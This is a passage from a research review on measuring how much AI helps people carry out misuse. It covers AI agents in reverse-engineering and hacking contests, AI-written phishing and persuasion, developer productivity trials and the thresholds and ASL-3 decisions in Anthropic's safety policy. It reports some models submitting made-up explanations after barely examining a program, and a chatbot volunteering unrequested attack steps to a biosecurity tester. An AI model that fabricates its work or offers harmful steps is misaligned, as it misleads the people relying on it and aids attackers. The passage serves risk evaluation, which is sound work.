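Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between assisted novices and experts, and concluded that AI brought novices up to the experts' level. But in groups this small, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two were equal. A significant gain for novices and a non-significant one for experts also doesn't prove that AI helped novices more, since that requires a direct test of the difference between the gains.

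The understanding rate can also mislead. Someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has the same rate as someone who scores 8 points in 80 minutes, but only the second person fully understands the program. The novices' gain could therefore come from working faster without understanding more. Such a gain would help less if an attacker had plenty of time but needed to understand the program fully.

### AI agents on the same tasks

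Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine newer AI models. Each model worked alone as an agent, choosing its own next steps and operating the software tools itself. The researchers ran each model five times on each program and compared it with the ten participants from the earlier trial who had the highest understanding rates on that program. The scores are out of 7.

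| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten participants | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Bottom ten participants | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The researchers could rule out that any of the three best models scored more than one point below the top participants on either program. These models took about 11 minutes per program, while the top participants averaged 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor or withdraw copies that people run on their own hardware.

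The other six models were much less reliable. Seventeen runs scored zero, and in most of those the model barely looked at the program before submitting a made-up explanation. A user with no skill in reverse engineering might not notice, and so would still need to know which model to trust.

This comparison between AI and unassisted people is imperfect. Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 participants on each program, apparently including those who had used AI on it. The grading may favour models, because it awards points for mentioning particular facts, and a person may leave out something that seems obvious. The programs were also small, whereas in a sample of 4,000 real programs, between 1.9% and 39.1% of each group were too big to fit all at once into even a very large model's working memory.

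A live competition covered a wider range of tasks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. Participants could use an assistant built on three Claude models, and the researchers also ran 12 agents based on the same models. The best agent earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in computing.

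The study had no randomly assigned group without AI, so it can't measure uplift, but it does show how people used the assistant. Before the contest, most participants expected to work with it by trial and error, but they often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the output within about 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. One expert who reviewed the chats thought some users were doing little more than passing text between the AI and the computer.

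How well people prompted the AI still seemed to matter. Users experienced with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for inexperienced users. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting held teams back more than the models' reasoning did, and that agents avoided this problem by directing themselves. This is plausible, but the agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the best ones could install and run whatever tools they needed. Better software could explain part of their lead.

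The agents in the contest solved a smaller share of the reverse-engineering challenges than the human teams. The newer models that Doria and colleagues tested matched very good participants at reverse engineering, but the test covered only two small programs.

### Fraud depends on volume as well as success

Phishing messages trick people into giving away information or installing harmful software. Wan and colleagues had several AI models attempt phishing in 250 simulated conversations, with another AI model playing the victim. Four people graded a small sample for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3 405B averaged 2.6 and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.9. The test compares AI models with one another, so it doesn't measure how much a model would help a human fraudster or how many real people would fall for the messages.

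A phishing trial needs real recipients. Researchers could recruit people who agree in advance to receive test messages, randomly assign them to receive messages written by a person, an AI, or a person using an AI, and count how many respond. However, the success rate per message could be a poor measure of the harm.

Suppose a fraudster can write 20 personal messages a day and 10% of them work, resulting in 2 victims. An AI writes 2,000 a day and 5% work, resulting in 100 victims. The AI is half as effective per message but produces 50 times as many victims per day. Researchers should therefore also report successes per hour of human work and per dollar. These figures would still be too high if email filters stopped most of the messages.

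AI can help the targets of fraud too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) studied 34 people who tried to identify phishing emails and 24 who tried to detect intrusions into a network. With AI, the email group wrongly flagged fewer genuine emails, which saves time but doesn't mean they missed fewer scams. The network group did miss fewer attacks. A trial that measures only how much AI helps attackers leaves out this benefit to defenders, so it can overstate the overall increase in harm.

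### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

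The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and the best could win up to £1,000. The AI still changed opinions more than any of these groups did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | AI's effect divided by theirs |
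|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

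The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI may therefore have less of an advantage in a phone call, where a listener can't take in 300 words as quickly as a reader can.

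Partners who made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. This is worrying for fraud and political manipulation, because persuaders may lose little by inventing facts.

At follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. This decay matters for a campaign that wants to change how people vote next year, but less for fraud, because the victim has already sent the money.

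None of these experiments measured uplift, because no persuader could use AI during a conversation. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent it. The coaching came closest. In it, 43 debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. But they still had to write every reply themselves, so this measures what they learned from the AI rather than what they could do while using it.

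The last column of the table therefore estimates how much each group would gain by handing the conversation over to the AI, which is not an uplift ratio. Members of the public would gain the most, because they are the least persuasive on their own and everyone who hands over the conversation ends up with the same persuader. Someone who stayed involved might do better than the AI alone by adding what they knew about the target, or worse, because reading and editing each reply would slow the replies.

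A real manipulator might also achieve less than these experiments suggest. The participants were paid to take part, while a manipulator has to find people and keep their attention. The AI was arguing for legal policies and a well-known charity, which a model has little reason to refuse, whereas a request to run a scam might trigger its safeguards.

### When an agent can do most of the attack

On the LAB-Bench biology questions, novices would have scored higher by simply copying the AI's answers. An attacker can make the same choice on a digital task, so the best result available is roughly:

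attacker's best result with AI = max(HAI, AI)

HAI is the assisted group's score and AI is the score of the AI alone, as in the ratios from Vaccaro and colleagues. Whenever the AI alone scores higher, its score is the better guide to risk.

The user's skill matters much less when the AI can carry out steps itself. Suppose an attack has four independent steps. A novice has a 30% chance of completing each one, an expert has a 90% chance, and the AI has an 80% chance at any step it is able to attempt. The novice hands over every step the AI can do, while the expert does better working alone.

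| Steps the AI can attempt | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 66% | 81 times |
| Three | 15% | 66% | 4.3 times |
| All four | 41% | 66% | 1.6 times |

A single step that the AI can't do is still enough to stop most novices. In biology, someone has to do the laboratory work, so trials with novices remain informative even when a model can answer every question. A hacking or persuasion task may have no step that the AI can't do.

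One person can also run many copies of an agent, so the number of attacks depends less on the number of willing attackers. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure would be lower because copies of the same model probably fail for similar reasons. An uplift ratio for a single user doesn't capture the effect of running many copies.

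One objection is that an AI tested "alone" still depends on researchers, who choose the model, write its instructions, connect its tools and give it a target. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI to use a strategy that earlier research had found especially persuasive. In the reverse-engineering study, Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, scored 3.2 out of 7 on the first program when it had to request pieces of code, and 6.8 when Doria and colleagues gave it the whole program at once. An inexperienced user might not know to make this change.

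But this kind of know-how is easier to pass on than hacking expertise, because once someone has built a good agent, others can copy it. A test of the AI alone therefore shows what a novice could do with a ready-made agent, which may not exist yet. Researchers should report how much expert work went into the setup so that readers can interpret the result.

Attackers also have to choose a target, pay for computing, avoid getting caught and get past the model's safeguards, all of which a test in a practice environment leaves out. In the hacking contest, 91% of the refusals and similar safety blocks occurred in the chats of people with little AI experience, often because they worded ordinary requests badly. Safeguards may therefore hold back beginners more than skilled users, though a beginner with a ready-made agent might not have to word the requests at all.

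Testing an AI alone doesn't replace a trial with a control group, and a low score doesn't rule out uplift. In 2024, Wan and colleagues ran Llama 3 by itself in 85 simulated attacks, and it failed every time it tried to exploit a weakness. Such a model might still help a person who could do the steps it couldn't.

For digital tasks, it therefore makes sense to test the AI alone first, which is cheap and easy to repeat, and to add people where it gets stuck. Researchers could give the AI a limited amount of help from a novice or an expert and measure how much further it gets. If it finishes the task only with an expert's help, the user's skill still matters, and a trial comparing novices with experts is worth the cost.

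## New routes to harm and new ways of working with AI

A success rate measures how much AI helped people but not how it helped them. Two trials could both find that AI doubles the success rate. In one, the AI may have answered a factual question that everybody was stuck on. In the other, it may have suggested a method that nobody had thought of. Researchers can often tell these cases apart if they recorded what participants did during the trial.

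The same records are useful for both improving legitimate work and assessing risk. If assisted novices rescue a failing cell culture in a way that no control participant tried, a laboratory manager learns a better way to train staff, and a biosecurity analyst learns that an obstacle to beginners may have weakened.

### Four ways AI can help

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test explanations of uplift, because knowing why one model helped makes it easier to predict what the next will do. They suggest that an AI might supply information the person lacks, speed up work the person could do more slowly, or propose an approach the person wouldn't have considered. It might also do a step for the person, which has become more common with AI agents. Each explanation predicts something different:

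| How the AI helps | What the records should show | What controls would need to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies missing information | Controls get stuck at a step, and assisted people ask the AI about it and move on | The missing fact |
| Speeds up known work | Both groups take the same steps, but assisted people finish sooner | More time |
| Proposes a new approach | Assisted people take a path that controls don't, and the idea first appears in the AI's reply | A short hint |
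| Does a step | The AI can complete the step alone, and people use its output almost unchanged | Someone else to do the step |

Researchers could use the last column to design extra control groups. One group might get the missing fact, another more time and another a hint. If one of them matched the group with AI, researchers could infer what the AI had contributed. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by giving every novice the key paper for their long virology task, but had no comparison group without the paper.

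People who had an AI do a step for them may be unable to repeat it once they lose access to the AI, unlike people who learned a fact or an approach from it.

### Which records separate them

Timings are most useful when researchers break them down by stage. If AI mainly supplies a missing fact, people should spend less time searching before their first serious attempt. If it speeds up the work, each attempt should take less time. People can do something else while an AI agent runs, so researchers need to record both the elapsed time and the time the person spent working.

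Step-by-step records show where people stop, and therefore which obstacles AI helps them get past. They can also show that AI mostly helps people get started, as the records from the Active Site trial suggested.

Transcripts show whether an idea came from the person or the AI, and whether the person had asked for it. They don't show whether the person would have thought of it without AI, so researchers also need to know which ideas occur to control participants, who work without AI. These participants have no transcripts, so researchers have to collect their notes and search histories instead.

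The AI-alone condition shows which steps the model can complete. If the model fails alone but people using it succeed, they must have contributed something, perhaps by noticing an error or asking again.

Participants' own accounts of how AI helped them are less reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 35% rated explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose detecting errors. Yet access to AI raised the share of responses with a major error correction by 37 percentage points (95% interval: 6 to 67). It had no significant effect on how often people explained things independently or did their own research. Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the gain than explanation. This suggestion is tentative because the interval is wide and language models labelled the responses.

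Search engines are bad at supplying corrections, because people who don't know they have made a mistake have no reason to search for one.

### Detecting a new route

Assisted people may have found a new route if they pass a step that no control participant passes, or if they reach the goal by a different path. Researchers need a list of the usual paths to detect a different one. Experts could write this list before the trial. Graders who don't know which group a participant belongs to could match each attempt to a listed path or mark it as "other".

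A path can be new to a participant but familiar to specialists. This matters little in a study of novices, because a standard technique can still be an important discovery for someone who had never heard of it. Researchers studying experts would also have to check whether the path was new to the field.

If no control participant passes a step, it doesn't follow that people can't pass it without AI. With no successes among n people, the highest success rate that is still plausible, using a one-sided 95% limit, is:

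highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no one in a group succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is 26% for a group of 10, 11% for a group of 25, and 3% for a group of 100. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 people with no successes. In a trial with 25 people per group and no successes among the controls, at least six assisted participants would have to pass for the difference to be significant in a two-sided exact test.

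Checking many steps makes false discoveries more likely. Suppose 3% of people can pass a certain step, with or without AI. With 25 people in each group, there is a 25% chance that at least one assisted participant passes and no control does. With ten independent steps like this, the chance that at least one looks like a new route rises to 94%.

Control participants may also fail because they ran out of time, had little reason to persist or never reached the step. Researchers could check a suspected new route by running a second trial of that step alone, with new participants who all start from a good result on the previous step. An extra control group could get a one-sentence hint. If the hint is enough for them to succeed, people lacked the idea itself, and publishing the finding could spread it. For a dangerous task, researchers might therefore have to report that a new route exists without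 describing it.

### Foreseeing an unfamiliar threat

Esvelt's small trial with biologists tested whether AI could alert them to a danger they hadn't recognised. It used a hypothetical biological threat from a technical report that wasn't yet public. Most of the report's authors had doubted the danger at first, so its conclusions weren't obvious even to leading scientists.

The twelve participants had an hour to predict what the threat would do. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, while two had only the web. Esvelt questioned two models himself, trying not to give away the answer.

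| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with only the web | 43.5 |
| A related magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, a smaller model, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Two control participants are far too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. A standard rank-based test could have found a significant difference only if both controls had done better than all ten assisted participants or worse than all ten.

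The gap between the scores of 28.5 and 80 is more informative, because both came from work with the same model. Participants mostly accepted Sonnet's first claims, including a wrong one that led them to underestimate the threat. Esvelt kept asking it to give examples and reconsider. He also knew the answer, and admits he can't rule out that his questions revealed some of it. His success could therefore reflect his knowledge or his persistence. A trial could separate the two by teaching biologists to question a model persistently without telling them anything about the threat.

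Esvelt proposes four stages of capability:

1. The model can't reason correctly about a threat, even with guidance from an expert who knows about it.
2. It may do so with that expert's guidance.
3. It may reveal the threat to an expert who doesn't know about it.
4. It may reveal the threat to an unskilled person.

Esvelt placed Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. A model opens a new route only at the third or fourth stage, so finding a model at the second could give developers time to prepare. But Esvelt says a model could skip stages, so developers might get no warning. Testers also need a threat that is still secret, because once its description is public, newer models may learn the answer in training and participants can look it up.

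### What expert testers report

Some biosecurity experts who test models for AI companies told the New York Times that chatbots had given them dangerous information they hadn't asked for, according to SFist, a San Francisco news site. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that one chatbot suggested further steps in a hypothetical attack, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. Experts also told the newspaper that an attack would still require significant expertise.

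These accounts suggest a hypothesis worth testing, which is that not knowing what to ask would be less of an obstacle for novices if chatbots volunteered the next step. In the Active Site trial, novices seemed to be held back partly by this obstacle.

But the accounts don't measure uplift. We can't tell from them how many conversations produced nothing useful, whether the suggestions would have worked, or whether another expert would have had the same ideas after an afternoon of searching.

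Researchers could test the hypothesis on a harmless problem. They would ask a model the same opening question many times and count how often it suggested a useful step that the question hadn't asked for. Experts without AI would list their own ideas, and graders would judge whether each idea was correct without knowing its source. An idea missing from every expert's list might be new, but with ten experts, even an idea that a quarter of the profession would have had could be missing from every list.

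### Teams that do worse than the AI alone

There is much more evidence about harmless work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the earlier analysis to cover generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both analyses use Hedges' g, a standardized difference between two averages, corrected for small samples.

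| Comparison | 2024 analysis (95% interval) | 2026 analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but there was typically no synergy: the person or the AI, whichever was better at the task, would have got a better result alone. The agreement is fairly persuasive because the two analyses share almost no studies. However, only 171 of the newer results included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

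The method may also exaggerate the shortfall. Suppose the person, the AI and the team were all equally good. One of the two solo scores would still come out higher by chance, and the team would look worse when compared with it. If each average came from 50 measurements, this would produce a g of about −0.08, which is too small to explain the whole result.

Results depended heavily on who was better at the task alone. In the 2024 analysis, the person and AI together beat either one alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

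On both tasks, people and the AI could have done better together than either did alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Together they came close to that figure on the birds but not on the reviews, probably because people who were good at identifying birds could also tell when to overrule the AI.

For a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone, the person needs to know when the AI is right, as well as how often. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a mathematical result that such a gain is generally impossible if the rule for combining their answers uses only each one's overall accuracy.

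This may explain why assisted novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial often scored below the AI alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, they scored 25% and the AI scored 49%. About 83% of them tried to check the AI's answers, but they may not have known enough biology to check well. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, but this doesn't prove that deferring helped, since they may have deferred more when the AI's answers were clearly good.

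Dividing the work between the person and the AI is one promising way to improve their joint results. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned each a separate part of the task in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both the person alone and whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains for people, though the earlier analysis had found no significant effect. These findings are exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

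*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends deciding when people and AI should make independent judgements before they communicate. This makes sense because people who see the AI's answer first may repeat its mistakes, which leaves fewer cases where one can correct the other.

The 2024 analysis included only studies that reported scores for the person alone and the AI alone, so it left out tasks that the person, the AI or both couldn't do alone but that they could do together. This gap matters for finding new routes to harm because such a task would be the clearest example of a new capability.

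### Software developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial of software developers is a well-known case of AI slowing people down. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task, so it could compare each person's work with and without AI.

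Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. This casts doubt on any study that relies on participants' estimates of how much AI helped, including Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2.

Other trials found that AI made people faster. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers finished a small, well-defined task 56% faster, and field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most in the field experiments. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a similar result for customer-support staff, with an average gain of 14–15%, and 34% for novices. An AI may have little information to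 add for people who know their own project well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, say the resulting data are unreliable. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

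Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people. METR thinks AI helped developers more than these estimates suggest.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated that AI sped developers up by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. Tasks missing from the trial could therefore change the result a great deal. For example, if all tasks were equally long, developers held back a third of them, and AI would have saved 50% of the time on those and 6% on the rest, the true average saving would be about 21%, but the trial would measure only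 6%.

Some developers also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks because they had agents. A trial measures only the tasks people submit, so it can miss work they would attempt only with AI. Similarly, a misuse trial restricted to one route can miss other routes that people would attempt only with AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models. Participants were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows how much more Fable 5 helped than Opus 4.6, but not the total uplift from either, because no group worked without AI.

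Practice can change the results too. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared work with and without agents on two days at a company. Developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor on both days. On the second day, the assisted code was closer to the unassisted code in quality and readability than on the first, but it mostly still didn't work as well. The agent matched or beat unassisted work on both days in only one task, which involved highly repetitive code.

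Even a large gain in speed on one step may make the whole job only a little faster. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers. Agents that worked alongside them increased lines of code by 741%, but software releases rose by only 20%. The researchers attributed the gap to "human bottlenecks" in the later stages, where people still have to review and test the code.

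If a step normally takes a share s of the total time, and AI makes it k times faster, the new total as a fraction of the old is:

new total = (1 − s) + s / k

If writing code takes 30% of the time a job requires and AI makes that step ten times faster, the whole job still takes 73% as long as before. An attacker who uses AI to save time on one step would face the same limit, but an attacker who uses it to get past a previously impossible step could gain much more, including the ability to carry out an attack they couldn't before.

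### From harmless work to misuse

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that findings about harmless tasks don't readily carry over to malicious ones, but some probably carry over better than others. One likely example is that people are poor judges of how much AI helped them, because a malicious aim shouldn't make them better at imagining how they would have done without it.

How well people work with AI probably depends on how quickly they find its mistakes. A hacker often sees at once whether a command works, while someone growing cells may wait days to see a result. Attackers may therefore learn sooner in hacking than in biology when to trust an AI.

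Secrecy could raise or lower uplift. Attackers may have to ask the AI vaguer questions, but they also can't ask colleagues for help, so even a mediocre AI might add more to what they could do alone.

Averages from ordinary work can also miss an increase in the number of people able to cause harm. Suppose an attack requires a score at least two standard deviations above the average without AI, which about 2.3% of people reach unaided. If AI leaves the average unchanged but raises the standard deviation by 25%, about 5.5% will reach that score. The number of people capable of the attack would more than double, even though an employer would see no average gain.

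Researchers could directly test how much the conditions of misuse affect uplift by giving two groups the same harmless task and randomly assigning AI access within each group. One group would work normally, while the other would have to hide its purpose from a monitor, would get no help from other people and would lose money if caught. If uplift were similar in both groups, productivity studies would be better evidence about misuse than Vaccaro and colleagues expect.

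## Using the results to decide on release and safeguards

A trial estimates uplift with a margin of error, but a developer has to make a definite decision about whether to release a model and with which safeguards. To link the estimate to that decision, developers use capability thresholds, which describe what a model might help people do and what precautions should follow.

### How developers word their thresholds

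Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, which covers known weapons, if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that might cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one, which covers new weapons, if it could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

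Other developers use shorter phrases. OpenAI's promise refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Vaccaro and colleagues quote a Google DeepMind phrase about assistance with "high impact cyber attacks". Neither phrase specifies how much help is too much. If the success rate rose from 1% to 3%, two assessors could disagree about whether the increase was meaningful, since it is a tripling but only two extra successes per hundred people.

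Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and concedes that they may disagree about what makes an argument good.

Anthropic's two thresholds also require different trials. Comparing novices with AI to novices without it provides evidence about the lower threshold. To test the higher one directly, researchers would have to check whether a team with the AI does about as well as a team with a leading specialist. Anthropic's trials with biologists have used either an internet-only control group or no control group.

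Anthropic (2026) revised the higher threshold in May 2026, saying the new version better tracks the threat. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. The change could still affect a decision, because a model that saved such a team months of work might have crossed the old threshold but would cross the new one only if it could replace a specialist.

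### The decision on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its lower threshold had much the same wording but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* lists among these better cybersecurity, defences against tricks for bypassing them, and extra systems to detect and refuse specific kinds of harmful request.

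One source of evidence was the trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of 8 to 10 people worked for up to two days and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. The institute compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. It apparently didn't count the trials that OpenAI and Meta had run on earlier models.

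According to *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises the system card, Anthropic treated an uplift ratio of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk in this trial. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic judged this close enough to 2.8 that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3.

The primer's entry on the trial doesn't explain why the limit was 2.8 rather than, say, 2 or 4. To justify a limit, a developer would have to estimate how a better score on a written plan changes the chance of a successful attack, how many people would try, and how much added risk is tolerable. Outsiders can check whether a result is below the limit, but they need those estimates to judge whether the limit is appropriate.

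The trial was also too imprecise to show which side of the limit Opus 4 was on. The primer gives each average a margin of 13 percentage points. If these are 95% intervals, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had a ratio of 1.7, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3. But if its margin was similar, its true ratio could have been as high as about 3.1, so the trial alone wasn't enough to be confident that Sonnet 4 was below the limit.

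Epoch AI asked at the time exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4. The trial was only part of the evidence. *System card*, a summary of the relevant chapter, also lists expert red teaming, virology tasks, knowledge questions and tests of whether the model could help someone evade screening of DNA orders. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company wasn't certain the model posed a severe bioweapon risk but hadn't ruled it out. Anthropic later called the decision precautionary.

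This requires the developer to show that a model is safe. A small, noisy trial should therefore lead to more caution, because a wide margin of error makes it harder to rule out a risk. That seems right here, since the safeguards blocked only a narrow range of topics and Anthropic could relax them if better evidence arrived. The weak point is the term "close enough", because a developer who hasn't defined it before seeing the result can count the same ratio for or against a model.

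### How Anthropic judged the same question in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it treats that model as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. The company judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

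A developer can treat a model as having crossed a threshold without having shown that it has. Anthropic (2026) describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and says the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

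Anthropic found this ambiguity manageable internally because it could add safeguards as a precaution. But it says the same uncertainty weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. A clearer trial result might therefore be most useful to people outside the company, who have less reason to accept the burdens of a precaution.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models past the lower threshold. It promises protections at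 least as strong, over a wider range of uses, for models past the higher one. If a trial showed that a model had crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic would therefore have to extend its safeguards, but that result alone wouldn't require it to withhold the model.

### Why results age

An uplift result describes one set of people using particular models at a particular time. Afterwards, users learn what to ask, developers release better models, and other companies build tools on top of them.

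Uplift can fall while the danger grows, because the tools available to the control group improve. Suppose 40% of people succeed at a task with a chatbot and 10% succeed without it, an uplift ratio of 4. A year later, search engines include much of the same help, and 30% succeed without the chatbot. If the chatbot hasn't changed and 40% still succeed with it, its uplift ratio has fallen to about 1.3, even though people without it are three times as likely to succeed as before.

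Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 is a reasonable shortcut for one release, but a long chain of such comparisons needs an occasional check against a fixed starting point.

Anthropic's policy has a fixed baseline for its higher threshold. As an example of the world without the model, a footnote gives one in which people have only the best AI of 2023. The lower threshold has no such date, although whether the baseline is fixed matters most there, because a novice's ordinary tools now include a great deal of AI.

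Running a trial against a 2023 baseline would be awkward. Researchers could give the control group an old model, if a developer had kept a copy, but they couldn't find many people who have learned nothing about AI since then, and the internet has also changed. Two control groups, one with an AI-free internet and one with current tools, would be a more practical compromise.

The same problem arises between competing companies. A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because rivals already sell something similar. If every developer argues this way, each release can look harmless while the total risk rises. Anthropic allows itself this kind of argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses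 significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues would forecast uplift from benchmark scores by fitting a regression to past trials, using different benchmarks for different harms. For biological weapons, they might use biology exams and tests of how reliably a model follows instructions; for hacking, tests of coding and of exploiting software flaws.

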